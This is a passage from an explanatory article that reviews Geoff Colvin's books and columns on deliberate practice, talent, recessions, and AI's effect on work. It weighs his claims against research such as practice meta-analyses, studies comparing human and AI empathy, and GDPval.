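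Ericsson is right that hours in front of a television shouldn't count as training, and a meta-analysis that includes them will understate the effect of good practice. But he changed the inclusion criteria after the results had come in, and his strict definition requires a teacher, which made little difference. In his own reanalysis with Harwell, the correlation with performance was 0.56 for practice under a teacher and 0.51 for practice without one, a gap too small to be reliable. Macnamara and Maitra found much the same in Cleveland. These findings help Colvin's case, since his four features never included a teacher.

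### What is left of the claim

Hambrick and colleagues distinguish whether practice makes a person better from whether differences in practice explain why some people are better than others. They agree with Ericsson on the first question, citing his early experiment in which a college student trained for more than 200 hours and went from remembering about seven random digits to remembering 79. They also accept that nobody becomes an expert without long training, so this part of Colvin's book holds up.

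Colvin's stronger claim was about differences between people. "More deliberate practice equals better performance", he wrote, and "Tons of it equals great performance". Evidence from chess players in Buenos Aires challenges this. By their own estimates, those who reached master level had needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of study and group practice. Ericsson and Harwell thought periods of half-hearted play might explain part of that range, but the highest figure is nearly eight times the lowest.

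None of this proves that the rest is talent, because the unexplained part includes measurement error, the age people start, intelligence and memory. Colvin could point out that intelligence isn't talent as he defined it. But he also promised that greatness "is available to you and to everyone", and the distinction doesn't help readers who lack the necessary intelligence or memory.

The result for professions matters most for a business book, but it is the weakest evidence in the meta-analysis. Colvin had cited insurance sales as a field where more practice meant better performance, and it is one of the four occupations that Macnamara and colleagues could include, along with programming, military flying and refereeing football. The overall correlation between practice and performance in these occupations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. That figure rests on seven results from 321 people,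 none from a study of managers, so it is weak evidence against Colvin's business advice and does not show that practice is useless at work. Colvin's main scientific source, Ericsson, applied stricter rules with Harwell that left no studies of professions, so he had no evidence he would accept in favour of the advice either.

Colvin's advice may not carry over well to management. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air. Much of management is closer to the unpredictable kind. Ericsson and colleagues had also contrasted deliberate practice with paid work, which they called "far from optimal" for learning because mistakes have serious consequences and people fall back on methods they trust. They noted that a baseball batter may see 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour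 game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length. Colvin was telling managers to practise while doing their jobs. His advice to set goals and ask for feedback is sensible and easy to try, but he was arguing by analogy from violinists and athletes.

### Reception and sales

The Wall Street Journal ran Philip Delves Broughton's review, "The Hard Work of Getting Ahead", on 29 October 2008, less than two weeks after the book was published. In May 2009, David Brooks drew on the book in a New York Times column arguing that deliberate practice, not a "divine spark", separates geniuses from the merely accomplished. Fortune's *Power point make your own talent* (2009), a post by a colleague who had recently written an article with Colvin, relayed Brooks's argument.

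Reviewers disagreed about what Colvin was claiming. In separate reviews, both titled *Talent Is Overrated*, Zimmet called the book "instructive and motivating" and took its message to be that talent is a myth, while Marshall understood Colvin to accept that talent is important but to argue that phenomenal success needs something more. Marshall was still doubtful, because the greatest athletes all seemed to him to have remarkable talent. Zimmet's reading is closer to what Colvin wrote in 2006, though Marshall's milder one is much closer to what the later research supports.

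Colvin also followed the research more closely than Gladwell did. Ericsson and Harwell objected that Gladwell had treated 10,000 hours as a magic number and never mentioned deliberate practice in *Outliers*. Colvin explained the term and based his book on it.

Penguin Random House, in promoting Colvin's 2015 book *Humans Are Underrated*, described *Talent Is Overrated* as a national bestseller translated into a dozen languages. The publisher's page for *Talent Is Overrated* also labels it a "Best Seller". Neither source names a bestseller list or gives sales figures, so the claim is hard to check.

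### The Upside of the Downturn

Colvin's next book, *The Upside of the Downturn* (2009), grew out of the financial crisis that was under way when *Talent Is Overrated* appeared. It offers ten strategies for getting through the recession and doing well after it. Colvin urges managers to reset their priorities and keep investing in their main business and their people while competitors cut back.

He had sketched part of the argument in *Guest post: Geoff Colvin's new take on talent* (2008), a few days after the talent book came out. A.G. Lafley of Procter & Gamble and Immelt of General Electric had both told him that they would never have become chief executives without the crises they had managed earlier. Colvin concluded that the recession was a chance to practise. He advised managers to decide exactly which abilities they wanted to improve, find a coach if possible, and keep attempting things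 they couldn't quite do.

Lafley and Immelt came through their crises with their careers intact. Colvin didn't quote any managers who lost their jobs in similar crises, and they might have described the experience differently. A recession also makes mistakes more expensive, and Ericsson thought people learn poorly at work because mistakes there are expensive.

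## Humans Are Underrated and his writing on AI and work

Around January 2012, Colvin played a round of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, and lost badly. He was moderating at the National Retail Federation's annual conference in New York, where IBM wanted to show retailers what Watson could do. Watson had beaten the quiz's two greatest champions almost a year earlier. In one category, each answer combined two film titles. Colvin was still working out a clue about Han Solo and Marty McFly when Watson answered "The Empire Strikes Back to the Future", and it went on to answer every clue in the category. Watson had no Internet connection, and its developers had slowed its buzzer to give people a chance.

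Colvin concluded from a quiz that Watson was smarter than he was (*In the future, will there be any work left for people*, 2014). One quiz can't establish that, but he had better evidence from other people's jobs. Software was sorting millions of legal documents for relevance, which young lawyers used to do at a high hourly rate, and a new robotic hand could pick up a credit card from a table.

Colvin thought technology had already changed the value of different skills three times. Early factories replaced craftsmen with low-skilled workers. In the twentieth century, electrified factories and bigger companies needed educated workers. From the 1980s, computers took over medium-skilled work such as bookkeeping, while the jobs of professionals and gardeners were safe. By 2014, he wrote, computers were threatening those jobs too.

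Technological unemployment is lasting job loss caused by machines taking over work faster than new work appears. Colvin wrote that it "may finally be here", but also that it was far too soon to say so. As one sign of trouble, he noted that American employment had taken 77 months to recover from the start of the last recession, compared with about 18 in earlier decades. That recession followed a severe financial crisis, so the slow recovery is weak evidence of technological unemployment.

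### What people will insist on

*Humans Are Underrated* came out the following year. Colvin set out its argument in a Fortune article with the same title (Colvin, 2015), which starts with experts who had underestimated computers.

| Task | Who doubted computers | What Colvin said happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Early researchers, mid-1960s | Google translated text and Skype translated speech, both free |
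| Chess | Hubert Dreyfus, 1972 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Driving | Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2004 | Google introduced a self-driving car six years later |
| Housework | Steven Pinker, 2007 | Robots climbed stairs, and one in a German laboratory unloaded a dishwasher |

The list is one-sided, because Colvin left out experts who had expected too much of computers. The housework example is also weak, since a laboratory robot is a long way from a machine people can buy. But he needed to show only that it is dangerous to say computers will never acquire a particular skill.

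So he asked instead which activities people will insist that other people perform, even if computers could do them. He named three kinds.

Colvin expected judges to keep their jobs because society wants an individual to be accountable for important decisions, though he was virtually certain that computers could judge parole cases better. Researchers in Israel had found that judges approved about 35% of parole applications over a day, but almost none just before lunch and 65% just after it. He thought generals, chief executives and political leaders would keep their jobs for the same reason.

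People also have to settle their own goals. Organisations keep changing their minds about which problem to solve, and Colvin argued that groups with different interests have to work this out among themselves.

Colvin put more weight on work that meets deep social needs. He argued that people evolved to depend on one another, so they want to follow human leaders and solve problems with other people. In his view, patients will want to hear a diagnosis from a doctor even if a computer produced it, partly so they can talk about it and know that somebody is listening.

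If Colvin is right, employers will increasingly pay for empathy, teamwork and storytelling. He used "empathy" to mean working out what another person thinks and feels and responding suitably. In Porchlight Books' *A Q&A with Geoff Colvin, Author of Humans Are Underrated* (2015), he reconciled the book with *Talent Is Overrated* by saying that people are born with general social abilities and improve them through deliberate practice. He was less encouraging in the article, which described how Southwest Airlines dismissed a well-qualified IT employee who disliked chatting in the hallway. He wrote that everyone can get better at dealing with people but that some won't want to, adding, "It's just the way they are."

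Even if Colvin is right that some kinds of work will stay with people, fewer people may be needed to do it. A judge can answer for rulings that software has drafted, and a doctor who mainly explains a computer's diagnoses can see more patients. Colvin had noticed this in 2014, when he predicted that star lawyers would do well partly because they wouldn't need many associates.

The book's subtitle, *What High Achievers Know That Brilliant Machines Never Will*, is a stronger claim than Colvin's argument needs. He explains why nobody should predict what machines will never do. His argument depends on what people want from one another, so it could hold even if machines knew everything high achievers know.

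### The evidence for a shift to social skills

Colvin cited a survey in which the research firm Oxford Economics and the consultancy Towers Watson asked employers which skills they would need most over the next five to ten years. Relationship building, teamwork, creativity in groups, cultural sensitivity and managing diverse employees ranked near the top, while business acumen and analysis did not. Colvin gave no percentages, and employers were reporting what they expected to want, which may differ from what they later paid for.

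Colvin's job counts are firmer evidence. The McKinsey Global Institute found that between 2001 and 2009 the United States lost 700,000 transaction jobs, such as bank teller, and 2.7 million production jobs, but gained 4.8 million "interaction" jobs, such as doctor and teacher. From the 1970s onward, education and health services more than doubled their share of all jobs, while leisure and hospitality increased theirs by about half.

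These figures show employment moving towards work with people, but they can't show that empathy is the reason. Doctors and teachers also need specialised knowledge that takes years to learn, and an ageing population needs more doctors whether or not they are empathetic. Growing occupations also don't necessarily pay well. In *What is the most valuable skill to have in a robot economy?*, Sugar pointed out that caring, teaching and social work are notoriously underpaid and seemed unlikely to become lucrative. Colvin told her he expected a "balancing", in which the winners would combine technical knowledge with social sensitivity.

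The company examples have a similar problem. American Express let its call-centre staff drop their scripts and try to understand the customer, and profit margins rose and fewer employees left. According to *The Empathy Solution* (2016), a review in strategy+business by the business journalist Edward Baker, the company had also begun hiring people from hotels and cruise lines instead of other call centres. Either change could have produced the improvement.

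Colvin also argued that empathy was becoming scarce. He relied on a 2010 meta-analysis by Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing, who pooled 72 studies of about 14,000 American college students and found a broad decline since 1979. Colvin blamed digital communication for weakening people's social skills, and told Porchlight that emailing and texting were "the weakest kind of interaction".

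Konrath and her colleagues later extended the data by about a decade and found that the decline had reversed. In *Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018* (2023), they reported that both concern for others and the habit of taking their point of view had been rising since 2008. Colvin could not have known this in 2015. But smartphones and social networks spread rapidly during those same years, so the later data count against his explanation for the decline as well as the idea that it was continuing. If empathy is not getting scarcer, there is also less reason to expect employers to pay extra for it.

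### Two objections

Baker found Colvin convincing on the value of empathy but thought he had overstated his argument. Baker wrote that computers might eventually learn to work in teams and tell stories, and "may even learn to care about our feelings". This is a good objection to the subtitle but a weaker one to the main argument, because Colvin had already accepted that machines could acquire social skills. His 2015 article opens with Pepper, a robot that reads emotions from people's faces and voices. Colvin needed to show that people would still prefer a human being, and he offered little direct evidence for that beyond an appeal to evolution.

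The other objection comes from the Mercatus Center's *Humans Are More Valuable than the Smartest Machine*, a mostly favourable review. It points out that someone who can tell what others are feeling can use that knowledge to manipulate them, so the future might belong to marketers and advertising executives as much as to caring doctors. Colvin's definition of empathy allows for this, because a reply can suit the person making it without being good for the person receiving it. One of his examples for Porchlight was reading a sales prospect's body language to respond to what the prospect isn't saying.

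This hardly affects Colvin's forecast about jobs, since companies pay for persuasion too, but it spoils his hopeful picture of an economy that rewards people for being "intensely human". A machine that is good at empathy could also manipulate people far more cheaply than a sales force.

### Experiments on human and AI empathy

Two sets of experiments published in 2025 come close to testing whether people prefer empathy from a person. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, by Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of somebody's good or bad experience and judged written replies to them. Some replies came from AI and others from people, including trained crisis responders in one experiment. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them overall,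 even when they knew which replies came from AI.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues measured how people respond to a reply when they believe a person wrote it. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI generated the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants found the replies labelled human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label made the most difference when a reply expressed shared feeling or care. Participants rated a reply lower when they suspected that a person had used AI to help write it. People who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over AI.

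These results are compatible. Rubin and colleagues kept the source of the words the same and changed only the label, while the other team compared replies that differed in quality. Together, the results suggest that people value a human author, as Colvin claimed, but that better writing can outweigh this preference. However, participants in the second comparison were judging replies to somebody else, and people in distress may care more about who is answering them.

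Both teams used written messages, which Colvin considered a poor substitute for meeting in person, so he could reasonably say that neither had tested a doctor sitting across from a patient. But much paid work now consists of writing to customers and colleagues, and his argument looks weakest there. The labelling studies also point to a problem he didn't discuss. If the benefit comes from believing that a person wrote the message, a company can get it by letting customers believe that, at least until they become suspicious.

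### Forecasts of a world without jobs

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Colvin applied the argument to top executives. In *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite* (Colvin, 2023), he reported that they now seemed to be among those most exposed to automation, although experts thought executives' jobs were safe for cultural reasons.

A year later, in *An AI-dominated future with no jobs could be a dream*, Colvin (2024) challenged forecasts that nobody would have a job. Elon Musk had said that "probably none of us" would, and the investor Vinod Khosla expected the need to work to disappear within 25 years in countries that adopted AI. Colvin compared these forecasts with a 1967 account by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of how Americans might have a 30-hour week and 13 weeks' holiday by 2000. Instead, the share of the population at work rose from 38% to 48%. Kahn and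 Wiener had assumed that productivity would keep growing as it had over the previous 20 years, but it slowed sharply. Colvin concluded that extending any trend for decades "is asking for trouble".

He gave three reasons to doubt that AI would eliminate all jobs. Nobody can foresee what new jobs will appear, just as nobody before the Internet expected people to earn a living as podcasters. People also want to deal with other people in person, and they are more fulfilled when they work.

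Colvin admitted that AI might take the new jobs too, so his first reason depends on the second. The third explains why people would want jobs but not why employers would offer them. His argument therefore rests mostly on the preference for human contact, as it did in the book. That preference could well preserve some jobs, which is enough to answer Musk, but it doesn't show whether there will be enough jobs for everyone.

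Colvin added that all this holds only "for as long as people are in charge". He had made the same assumption in 2015, when he told Porchlight that he took warnings from Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates about AI seizing control "very seriously" but had heard nobody suggest it would happen soon. He repeated the assumption in October 2025 in *Tilly Norwood is a warning and a lesson to humans* (Colvin, 2025), about an AI-generated film actor. Whoopi Goldberg had told viewers they could always tell such actors from real ones. Colvin thought this would stop being true, but wondered whether audiences would ever make a star of somebody they knew wasn't real. Early film producers had tried to keep their actors anonymous, but gave up because audiences insisted on knowing who they were.

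Customers and audiences may insist on people, but executives decide how many to employ. Colvin's November 2025 column *In the age of AI, CEOs quietly signal that layoffs are a badge of honor* described chief executives who were proud of having fewer staff. Amazon was cutting 14,000 jobs and Verizon 15,000, and UPS had eliminated 48,000 that year. Colvin called AI "the obvious explanation". Amazon's chief executive had said that AI would shrink its corporate workforce, but Colvin gave no comparable evidence for UPS or Verizon. The column still reveals a gap in his condition that people remain in charge, because those people can choose to employ fewer workers.

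A few weeks earlier, in *A recession could test whether AI is truly fueling an economy* (Colvin, 2025), he had suggested a way to find out how many jobs were at risk. Companies put off unpleasant layoffs until a recession forces them to act, so the next recession might show how many workers they no longer needed. He wrote that this happened after the 2001 recession, when employers had already been using the Internet to reduce staff. He also cited Bank of America, which had shrunk from 285,000 employees to 213,000 over 15 years while going from a $2 billion loss to a $27 billion profit. That comparison starts soon after the financial crisis and covers many years before generative AI, so it is poor evidence of AI's effect. New technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, but he was still undecided about whether this time would be different.

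Colvin's articles on AI concern work and business. In April 2026, less than four months before he retired, he published the last of them to return to the closing question of his 2014 article, what people will do better than computers. In *What work will be left for people to do?* (Colvin, 2026), he wrote that the 2014 article "did not foresee the AI revolution", because he had concentrated on the growth of processing power. His admission is fair about the cause, though he had been right to expect trouble for highly skilled workers. He called the article's closing question arguably still the bottom line. But in *Humans Are Underrated* he had told readers to stop looking for things computers can't do and ask what people will insist on getting from one another.

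The 2014 article predicted that computers would be 32 times more powerful in a decade, which is five doublings at one every two years. In 2026 Colvin wrote that AI's power was doubling every few months, and that if it doubled every three months, AI would be about a million times more powerful in five years. His arithmetic is right, since five years allow 20 doublings, which multiply power by 1,048,576. In 2015 he had given the same million-fold figure for computing power over 40 years.

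He gave no source for the three-month rate and didn't explain how he was measuring power. He had been more careful the previous October in *OpenAI study suggests AI may be about to eclipse human expertise* (Colvin, 2025). That column discussed *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, which tests AI on digital work from 44 occupations. Experts compared the AI's work with that of human professionals without knowing which was which, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, came within a few percentage points of matching the professionals. OpenAI's models had more than tripled their share of results at least as good as the humans'. Colvin noted that they would overtake people within months if this continued, which he called "a big if".

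The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that scores had doubled or tripled, depending on the measure, between GPT-4o in spring 2024 and GPT-5 about 15 months later. At that rate, scores would rise 16- to 81-fold in five years. The comparison is rough, because a score capped at 100% can't keep doubling and a model may improve much faster at some tasks than at others. A three-month doubling is plausible for a particular skill over a short period, but Colvin's million-fold figure requires it to continue for five years. He had warned readers about that kind of extrapolation in 2024.
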